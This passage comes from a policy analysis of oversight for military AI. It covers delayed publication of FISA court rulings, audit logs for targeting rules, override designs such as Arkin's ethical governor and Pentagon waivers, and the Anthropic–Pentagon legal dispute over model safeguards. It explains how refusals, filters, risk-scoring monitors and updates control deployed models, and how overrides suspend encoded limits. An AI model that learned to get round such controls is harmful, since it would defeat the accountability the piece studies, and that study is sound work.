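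The scheme can't force disclosure, because the Pentagon could refuse or destroy the random number. The Pentagon could instead encrypt each entry and split the key among five holders, such as a court, two congressional committees and two inspectors general, so that any three could decrypt it on the agreed date. But the President largely controls classification, and holders who published an entry against his wishes could face prosecution unless Congress had authorised them to publish it.

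### Publishing the surveillance court's rulings

Since 2015, the United States has tried requiring that secret legal interpretations be disclosed after a delay. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears the government's requests to conduct surveillance, mostly in secret. In 2006 it approved the collection of phone records from most Americans under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned of this interpretation only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked a court order.

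Section 402 of the USA FREEDOM Act, as now codified, requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every ruling by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court or its appeals court that contains "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law", and to publish it as fully as practicable. The Director may redact passages or withhold a ruling on national security grounds, but if a ruling is withheld, the Director must publish the Attorney General's summary of the legal interpretation. The duty doesn't cover opinions by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC).

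Releases under the law started slowly. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that more than a year after the law passed the government had not released any older rulings under it, and went to court to argue that the duty covered them. The government did release newer rulings, but after a delay. The court's ruling of 18 November 2020 became public 159 days later, according to Lawfare's *Summary*, and one from April 2022 took about a year. The 2022 ruling listed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter post that favours a warrant requirement.

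Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the same database. The FBI had told Congress that it couldn't count its searches for Americans, but a ruling released in 2019 showed that it could, according to *Wyden Statement on New Revelations About Spying on Americans*, from the office of Senator Ron Wyden. Congress had renewed the program the year before, so it voted without that correction.

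In 2024 Congress tightened the rules on searches and set a 180-day limit for reviewing rulings. FBI searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which summarises work by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The staff inferred that the new rules had deterred unnecessary searches. Because published rulings had given Congress much of the evidence for those rules, the drop in searches is the best sign that disclosure can change what an agency does.

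In 2026 the system failed to get a ruling published on time. The ruling is still secret, but the press reported, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, that on 17 March the court approved another year of collection but objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the ruling's release by 15 May. Senator Ron Wyden's office said the administration ignored them. In July Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, told senators that he expected publication before the statutory deadline, which two senators put at 13 September. The ruling was 72 days overdue when the privacy group EPIC sued for it on 24 November, according to Rijo's *US surveillance ruling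 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026).

The government may have a technical defence, because the statute counts 180 days from the start of the review, and the senators' date assumes that the review began on the day of the ruling. But the administration promised in its own public documents to complete a review "within 180 days of issuance", according to a WIRED report that the news site Drudge Retort carried as *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed, though the statute makes no exception for appeals. The Attorney General has also not published the summary that a waiver requires.

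Officials want Congress to renew Section 702 in December, so members may vote before the public can read the ruling. The duty to disclose such rulings worked fairly well while administrations cooperated, but failed when disclosure threatened a vote the administration wanted to win. A commitment in a public log would not have helped, because nobody suspects the government of altering the ruling.

### What a log cannot show

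The filters show how a change can go unrecorded without anyone tampering with the log. The agencies had to record each search for an American, but officials did not at first regard narrowing a wider search to one person as a separate search. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article, points out that these searches were therefore left out of audits and the annual count. A government fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling put the FBI's compliance at 98.9 per cent, but auditors can check only searches that were recorded. The Justice Department has since decided that using the filter counts as a search.

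The targeting program could have the same gap. An engineer might add a screen called "vehicles of interest", showing trucks that score between 0.80 and 0.95, and class it as a display option. If the staff began choosing targets from that screen, the required certainty would fall in practice with no entry in the log. Logging rules should therefore cover any change to which vehicles the staff see, however engineers classify it.

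A false reason leaves no technical trace either. An officer could write that the smugglers carry weapons when the intelligence showed only that they use the same road as the armed group, and every signature would still be valid. But the officer could not replace that reason with a better one after a bad strike without detection, so an investigator could compare the original with the evidence. A log would also reveal that somebody had deleted a memo but could not restore it, so somebody else must hold a copy.

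A shift in a model's judgement is the hardest change to record. Retraining changes the model's hash, but the hash does not show that farm trucks are now at risk. Only the test results in the entry could show that, and a supplier that updates the model on its own computers may leave no entry.

### Who should receive the records

A record changes little unless it reaches someone who can read it, doesn't answer to the people who made the change, and can do something about it. No single recipient has all three advantages:

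| Recipient | Access | Independence from the executive | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Can read classified entries but not discuss them publicly | Strong, but weaker when the President's party is in control | Money, statutes and hearings |
| Inspectors general | Widest access inside their own agency | Weak, since the President can dismiss them | Investigate and recommend |
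| Courts | Only what a case or a statute brings to them | Strong | Can order a change if they accept the case |
| Allies | What Washington shares | Strong, though many rely on American protection | Withhold intelligence or bases |
| The public | Hashes at once, contents after a delay | Strong | Votes, publicity and lawsuits |

Committees received the March ruling within weeks, but classification limited what members could do with it. Wyden (2026) told fellow senators on 3 June that the court had found "serious abuses", but put the details in a classified letter that they had to read in a secure office. The Intercept (2026) reported that in April, during the fight over renewing Section 702, the Intelligence Committee's chairman warned him of consequences over classified material. A 1976 resolution lets the Senate vote to publish classified information over the President's objection, but the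 Senate has apparently never done so.

Reading the ruling may have affected some votes. Representative Thomas Massie saw it and wrote in April that the Constitution required him to vote against renewal, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026), but he had long opposed the program. The House rejected a short extension in June, mainly over the President's choice of acting intelligence director, and Section 702 lapsed. Collection continued because the court's approval runs until March 2027. If Congress ended its authorisation to fight the smugglers, their entry in the targeting program could likewise remain active, unless its expiry date were tied to the authorisation.

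The Justice Department's inspector general reported useful facts about the FBI in October 2025, including that the bureau's auditing office was understaffed. The Pentagon's inspector general has less freedom. The Secretary of Defense can stop some of that office's audits on national security grounds, though Congress must then receive a statement. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

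The surveillance court had the most direct effect, since it reportedly ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters. It could do that because the law requires them to seek its approval every year, whereas no court approves targeting rules. Outsiders have had little success in ordinary litigation over secret rulings. In 2015, lawyers from Yale Law School told the surveillance court that it had not acted on a request for access to its opinions, although written arguments had ended in December 2013. The Supreme Court later declined to hear whether the public has a right to see those opinions, a decision that *Wyden Renews Call to End Secret Law*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, criticized.

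Allies can act without winning a vote or a lawsuit. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats because it considered the American strikes illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed the report. The strikes continued, so an ally's refusal may do more to keep that ally out of an operation than to stop it.

The public can't rely on requesting records after a rule has changed. The Justice Department estimated that it would need 620 days to process one legal memo, on the President's acceptance of a jet from Qatar, and then withheld all of it, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ refuses to release Qatari jet memo*. Automatic disclosure on a fixed date would let outsiders see the records without suing, if officials obeyed the requirement.

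One design would give different readers different views of the same log. *Seldom* (2024) proposes "translucent ledgers" for an anonymity network whose operators can sometimes unmask a user. The public sees the unmasking requests and the reasons for them after a delay, while authorised outsiders can inspect selected entries at once and verify them with Merkle proofs. The ledger can also publish running statistics. A military version could show committees and inspectors general full entries within days, and publish the number of changes in force that loosen the rules.

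### Does disclosure teach an enemy the system's limits?

Publishing some of this information would help an enemy. An armed group could exploit a published certainty threshold, or hide until a permission ended if it knew the permission lasted 90 days. Even the size of a public log might warn an enemy if new entries tended to surge before an offensive. The Pentagon could hide that pattern by publishing one log root a day and filling the log with blank entries.

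The objection to disclosure is weaker for legal reasoning. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) argues that the government can fully publish its data-collection procedures and still protect the content of each investigation. Disclosure is riskier in war, because an enemy can exploit a general rule as well as a specific one, for example by parking military vehicles beside clinics. But the enemy already knows from the law of armed conflict that clinics are protected.

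Experience with surveillance rulings also counts against the broadest form of the objection. After about a decade of released opinions, nearly two-thirds of the President's daily intelligence briefs in 2025 contained information from Section 702, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's summary. Publication did not ruin the program, though nobody can measure what the agencies would have collected if the opinions had stayed secret.

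Whether to announce that the smugglers now count as enemy forces is a harder question. The military would lose the element of surprise, and some drivers would disappear. Others might stop working for the network, which would weaken the armed group without a strike, and people who know they are targets can surrender. A commander planning a raid for tonight has a good reason to delay the announcement, but only until the raid is over.

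The delay before disclosure could therefore differ between fields of the record. The legal source and the reason could be disclosed 180 days after the change, and the threshold 180 days after it stops being used. Renewing a setting should not restart the delay for its legal reasoning, since officials could otherwise keep the reasoning secret for the whole war by renewing a permission every 90 days.

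## Emergency overrides that suspend legal limits

Collecting signatures takes time, and a unit under attack may have only seconds to act. Designers therefore often add an override, which temporarily suspends an encoded rule. A stopping override halts a system that would otherwise act, and a permitting override lets a system act where a rule forbids it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who designed both kinds for armed robots, told Communications of the ACM that the stopping override is "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". The permitting override is for an operator who insists on an attack that the robot's rules have blocked.

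Wrongly permitting an attack is harder to reverse than wrongly stopping one. If the hypothetical targeting program controlled an armed drone, an officer who stopped it by mistake would let an enemy truck escape, but she could usually restart it. She couldn't undo an attack she had wrongly permitted. One person should therefore be able to stop the drone at once, without giving a reason. Stopping a weapon can still be dangerous, because a ship's crew that switches off its missile defence at the wrong moment may die, and an enemy who could send the stop signal could disarm a whole force. The drone should check that the signal is genuine, but it should not wait for a second person to agree.

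### Arkin's two-key override

In Arkin's design, software called the ethical governor checks each attack against encoded limits from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and withholds permission to fire if the attack would break one. A separate component, the responsibility advisor, handles the overrides that can reverse the governor's decision. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, set out what it would take to overrule a refusal:

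1. The screen shows the operator every limit that the attack would break and explains why. He must tick each one.
2. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, enter separate codes.
3. The software logs the override and immediately notifies military lawyers and international authorities.

The operators then accept full responsibility, because the robot is no longer acting autonomously. Stopping an attack requires none of these steps.

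The ticked list and the automatic notice are the best parts of this design, since an operator could hardly claim later that he did not know which limit he was breaking. The second key is weaker because an immediate superior probably has the same information as the operator and wants the same mission to succeed.

Arkin and his co-authors were unsure whether the permitting override should exist. They took the case for it from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that a leader facing imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt. But they thought it might be wise to leave the override out, so that the robot "can only err on the side of not firing".

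One detail would be dangerous if engineers copied it literally. The design uses a single override signal that reverses whatever the governor has decided, a logical function called exclusive-or. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator cancels it. Children then walk towards the truck, and the governor withdraws its own permission while the operator's signal is still on:

| Moment | Governor's decision | Override signal | Result with one reversing signal | Result with a separate stop |
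|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator cancels the attack | Fire | On | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Children approach | Do not fire | Still on | Can fire | Does not fire |

Arkin and colleagues also describe the stop as setting the permission directly to "false", which would avoid the problem. The safest logic uses separate signals for the permitting override and the stop. The weapon may fire only if nobody has sent a stop and either the governor or a valid permitting override allows it.

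### The waiver in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's best-known override suspends the review of a weapon, not the rules encoded in it. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, any of three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase.

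The four officials who may request a waiver also conduct the reviews, so an under secretary who expects a colleague to reject a weapon can ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver instead. With the invented 20% error rate used earlier, three reviewers would let through 0.8% of bad weapons, while one requester and the Deputy Secretary would let through 4%.

The waiver leaves in place the duties to test the weapon, to design it for appropriate human judgement and to obey the law of war. The directive's 2012 edition expressly excluded the legal review from waiver. The 2023 edition lists no such exception, but the military services' own duty to arrange a legal review appears in a section that the waiver does not cover. A waiver does remove the step in which senior officials confirm that the services completed this review in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel.

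The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and requires no notice or later review. Congress has since required notice that includes the waiver's expected duration, but the waiver does not automatically end on the expected date. Outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever issued a waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo" senior review, which could mean that none qualified or that somebody had waived the requirement.

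### Why necessity does not excuse a breach

The law of armed conflict already takes military necessity into account, though a commander in trouble may feel that necessity justifies overriding any rule. The law professor Francis Lieber drafted a code for the Union Army, which President Lincoln issued in April 1863. Lieber defined military necessity as measures that are indispensable for winning the war "and which are lawful according to the modern law and usages of war". By this definition, an unlawful act can't be a military necessity. Lieber did let a commander "in great straits" refuse to take prisoners if keeping them would endanger his own force. The Hague Regulations later banned declarations of no quarter and made no such exception.

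Some German writers of the late nineteenth century took the opposite view, known as Kriegsraison, that necessity overrode the laws of war whenever obeying them would prevent victory. American judges at Nuremberg rejected this doctrine in the Hostages case of 1948, the trial of German generals for the reprisal killing of thousands of civilians in the Balkans. The tribunal held that "military necessity or expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules".

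The same tribunal accepted necessity where a rule allowed for it. The Hague Regulations forbid the destruction of enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. General Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, but they did not do so in force. The judges convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on the information he had.

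The judges in the 1948 Krupp case said that the governments that wrote the laws of war knew that one side must lose every war. This was their answer to the Kriegsraison argument that no state will accept defeat to keep a rule. The necessity defence that Bybee offered interrogators in 2002 was for individuals under American criminal law, and it could not have made torture lawful under the Convention against Torture.

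An override may suspend policy but not law. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. According to the Pentagon's announcement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum does not authorise violations of law.

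### Which of the four settings an override may suspend

Software can respect that boundary only if it records which limits come from law. In the hypothetical program, most settings combine law and policy:

| Setting | What the law requires | What an override could suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forces | Nobody may target civilians | Nothing; troops under attack may already fire in self-defence at people who are not on the list |
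| Certainty of 0.95 | Attackers must take feasible steps to verify a target and treat a doubtful one as civilian | The margin between 0.95 and a lower floor that lawyers have fixed in advance, say 0.85 |
| Senior approval above two expected civilian deaths | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive | The senior commander's approval, if a junior officer makes the same legal judgement |
| Protected places | Hospitals and mosques keep their protection unless the enemy misuses them | Any extra buffer zone that policy adds around them |

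A hospital loses its protection if the enemy fights from it and ignores a warning. That is a change in the facts, so the staff should present evidence and use the ordinary approval process to remove the hospital from the system's list of protected sites.

The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property, which the United States joined in 2009, gives special protection to a small number of sites. A force may withdraw that protection only for "unavoidable military necessity", and only while the necessity lasts. The officer who decides must command at least a division and must warn the enemy if circumstances permit. The officer's side must also report its reasons in writing to an international official.

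*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) gives each encoded limit a flag that shows whether it is active for a mission. A second field recording the limit's legal source would let the software prevent some limits from being switched off. Without that field, an operator who overrides a prohibition may not know whether he is relaxing a policy or committing a war crime.

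Lawyers can also reinterpret whether a limit comes from law or policy. Before the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual in 2023, a programmer might well have recorded the presumption of civilian status as policy, and an override could then have suspended it. Changing a limit's source from law to policy should count as loosening the limit, since it exposes the limit to every later override.

An override that permits a blocked attack is most useful when the program has the law or the facts wrong. Suppose an armed group fires rockets from beside a clinic that closed last year but is still on the program's list of protected sites. An attack may be lawful, but the program rejects it. An officer can attack without the program if it only recommends targets, but if it controls a weapon that fires by itself, she would need an override to avoid the refusal in battle that Pentagon leaders fear. She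 should have to state which entry is wrong, so that a reviewer can check her claim and correct the list.

### What hospitals know about emergency access

Hospitals have far more experience with overrides than armies do. Under a procedure called "break the glass", a doctor can open a patient record she normally can't see, for example when the patient arrives unconscious. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, she must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards. She doesn't need approval first, because the patient might die while she waits.

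Staff can come to rely on such access. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. These figures don't show how many staff lacked a good reason, but they suggest that ordinary permissions were too narrow for the work. Use on this scale also makes later review impractical. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 50,000 records would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

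Automatic notice looks more promising. In 2018 the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened records without authority. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a trial in which 219 of them received a warning email the same night and the other 225 did not. About 2% of those warned did it again, compared with 40% of the others. The email cost almost nothing, but these employees were snooping rather than using an emergency procedure, and combat puts very different pressures on people.

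For an attack, a second approval is also worth some delay, but the choice of approvers matters. Suppose again that each approver independently accepts 20% of bad requests and is reachable 90% of the time:

| Arrangement | Bad override passes | Lawful urgent override blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Two named approvers | 4% | 19% |
| Any two of five | 26% | 0.05% |
| Two posts, each with a stand-in who decides only if the first person is unreachable | 4% | 2% |

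Requiring approval for an override from any two of five people stops fewer bad requests than requiring it from one designated person, because the officer can ask all five until two agree. If stand-ins decide only when the designated person is unavailable, the officer cannot turn to them after a refusal.

Review after an emergency override works best when the reviewer is independent and can impose a consequence. In an emergency, the Attorney General may start foreign intelligence surveillance without a court order, but must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally can't use what it collected as evidence. A reviewer can't reverse an air strike, but could withdraw the permission before the next one. The Pentagon may not be ready for such review. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog,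 three of 10 officials working on military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Temporary powers that Presidents keep renewing

An expiry date seems the simplest safeguard, and Congress has tried it on emergency powers. In 1973 a Senate committee found four emergencies still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933 and one from the Korean War. Together they gave the President about 470 special statutory powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on those declarations. Under the act, a new emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider ending each one every six months.

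Renewal takes only a published notice and a message to Congress. By the summer of 2025, Presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the act, and nearly 50 were still in force. President Trump has declared others since, including one over Cuba in January 2026. The oldest still in force dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of November 1979, and every President since Jimmy Carter has renewed it. Three days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush declared an emergency that lets the Pentagon call up reservists, and his successors have renewed it too.

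Neither house of Congress voted on ending an emergency until 2019. Since the *Chadha* decision, Congress can end one only with the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. It has done so once, in 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency. The age of the remaining emergencies shows that a one-year limit achieves little when the person who holds a power can renew it alone. Their age is not by itself evidence of abuse, because most of them support economic sanctions that many members of Congress want.

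Some of the Pentagon's temporary rules have also lasted for years. A Department of Defense instruction from 2012 limited urgent policy memoranda to six months unless an official extended them, and barred their use for permanent changes. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the public list of its policies, showed in 2026 that officials had extended one memorandum from July 2013 to July 2026 and two from January 2017 to January 2027. Officials prolonged one of these, which concerns online shopping for veterans, without any sinister reason.

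For the targeting program, renewing an override should therefore be harder than starting one. Suppose two duty officers may lower the required certainty from 0.95 to the floor of 0.85 for 24 hours. When the time runs out, the program automatically restores 0.95, even if it has lost contact with headquarters. A second day requires signatures from three of the five keyholders, and the program does not allow a third. It must also limit the total hours under override each month, or a commander could start a new override an hour after the last one ended. A commander who still needs the lower setting after two days has had time to seek the change through the ordinary approval process.

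## What AI developers and the Pentagon may each change

A duty officer can override only the limits that the armed forces control. When a targeting program relies on a company's language model, some limits are in the model's training or in software that the company runs. The company may also have written limits into a contract that it cannot enforce. Where the model runs largely determines which limits each side can change.

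### Six levers over a supplied model

Training sets a model's general behaviour, including what it refuses to do. Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers and can block them. Standing instructions are written directions the model reads before each request. Whoever hosts the model controls the computers it runs on and can usually see how people use it. Updates replace one version of the model with another, and withdrawal ends access to it.

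| Lever | Model in the developer's cloud | Copy on government networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer, but only before delivery |
| Filters | Developer, at any time | Whoever runs the copy |
| Standing instructions | Developer and customer | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Hosting | Developer, which can check how customers use the model | The Pentagon or its contractors |
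| Updates | Developer, possibly without notice | Developer builds them and the Pentagon decides whether to install them |
| Withdrawal | Developer can cut off access | Developer can only refuse to supply the next version |

The best-documented example on government networks is Claude Gov, the models that Anthropic built for national security agencies. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the undisputed record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, commercial Claude can sometimes block a harmful request as it arrives. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

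Anthropic also cannot patch a Claude Gov model as a company patches ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before officials approve it. Training is therefore the only technical control whose effects remain in a model after delivery. According to *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a blog post that summarises a sworn statement by the company's head of public sector work, Anthropic has also used training to suit the government, by fine-tuning a Claude model for classified use.

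Suppose the hypothetical targeting program used a language model to read intelligence reports on the smugglers, and the supplier decided that phone records alone should never link a driver to them. In its own cloud, the supplier could add a filter that would eliminate some of the 84 recommendations the same day. It could also remove a filter that had been keeping farm trucks off the list. No keyholder would have voted on either change. On a government network, a new filter would have no effect until the Pentagon installed it.

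### What three developers reportedly agreed to

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Open's *The Claude War*. The terms that later became public differ most in who controls the safety measures:

| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of safety measures | The Pentagon and its contractors, once Anthropic had delivered the model | OpenAI, which claims "full discretion" | Google must reportedly adjust its safety settings when the government asks |
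| Company's power over a military operation | None technically; a contract term excluded two uses | It can apply its own safeguards, within the contract | Reportedly no veto |
| Evidence | Court record | OpenAI's published account and extracts from the contract | Press reports that rest on one unnamed source |

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, but says in its published account that it provides its models only through the cloud, runs the safety system itself and keeps cleared employees involved. It also says that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Nobody outside has seen the whole contract or can check whether another clause limits this discretion.

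If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI kept more practical power than Anthropic had. A filter in OpenAI's system could stop a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. Anthropic's contract explicitly banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but its model would have kept running if the Pentagon had ignored the ban. The Pentagon punished Anthropic, which had the stricter contract, even though OpenAI's control over its safety system would let it interfere more easily.

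Google's reported terms give the government the most control. They require the company to adjust its safety settings on request, so its safety measures last only as long as the government wants them. The account of these terms comes from one unnamed person and is weak evidence of the exact duty. It may omit conditions, such as a right to refuse an adjustment that would break the law.

### From "any lawful use" to a supply-chain risk

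The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

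Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

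Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed him to impose that ban on contractors.

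On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Secretary exclude suppliers from the Pentagon's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power with a broader definition of risk. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, from September 2025. It accepted that Claude raised some concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier but thought the government's response had serious legal problems.

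The government's reasons came largely from a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, had finished on 2 March. He cited Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press, its ability to alter its models, and a remark by an Anthropic executive to a defence contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), media reports in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The record doesn't show whether the executive questioned the operation's legality or Claude's competence.

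On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Five days later, Anthropic sued in two courts, because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the 2018 act.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic* explains that she was deciding whether the government could treat a company this way for refusing, not how the Pentagon should use Claude. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency suspension of her order.

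Her final ruling of 27 August found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years. During that time, the Pentagon granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Michael's memorandum linked the growing risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

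The government replied that an official trying to punish speech would not have kept negotiating afterwards. Judge Lin thought the continued talks helped Anthropic's case, because they suggested that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and then quietly reach a deal. At the hearing, government counsel would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional.

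She also held that the government should have warned Anthropic and let it respond before making the designation. Michael's main fear had been that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, and the company could quickly have explained why it couldn't. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit.

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Judge Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code. Openly refusing a contract term is very different. The statute also requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the letters to Congress contained no such discussion. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, yet Michael wrote it while negotiating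 the contract.

Judge Lin ruled only partly for Anthropic. She rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her ruling lets the Pentagon lawfully end its contracts with the company. She refused to delay the ruling for seven days, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*.

Her finding on motive is persuasive for the public posts and for Hegseth's ban on contractors, which went far beyond protecting military software. It is harder to tell whether the formal designation was a response to speech or to refusal, because Michael's memorandum listed the contract terms before the press statements and could support either motive.

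### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

On 3 September the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the court agreed and upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in No. 26-1049. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. They had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about section 3252, whose definition they considered narrower.

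The 2018 act refers to the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that a person can manipulate a product without a bad motive, and that a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks could do so. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to support the government in this case, had argued similarly that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

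When it considered less intrusive measures, the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. It held that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to change his mind on 3 June. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records that all three judges had called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation in April, when the court declined to suspend it.

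Judge Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Sabotage and maliciously introducing functions are deceptive and hostile, so she thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only similar conduct. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give in to Hegseth or risk the same designation.

The statute's wording partly supports each side. "Any person" is clearly broader than "adversary", which favours the majority. But if any influence over a product's function counts as manipulation, Congress had little reason to include the word "maliciously". The phrase "extract data" doesn't settle the matter, since it could mean theft or an ordinary technical process.

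Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical commentary, asks whether the majority's reading would also cover a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone, or a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills. The logistics example is weak because the act concerns the manipulation of a product. The cloud example is good because nearly every cloud company can stop its service, and having a legitimate reason to stop it doesn't remove that power.

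### Could Anthropic alter a deployed model?

Both courts accepted that Anthropic cannot access a Claude model already running on the Pentagon's classified systems. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually told Judge Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

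The courts disagreed about how much future versions of a model matter. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, so a possible fault in a future version could not justify an emergency. The majority answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority is right that the Pentagon can't refuse all updates in the long term, since an old model would fall behind those of rivals.

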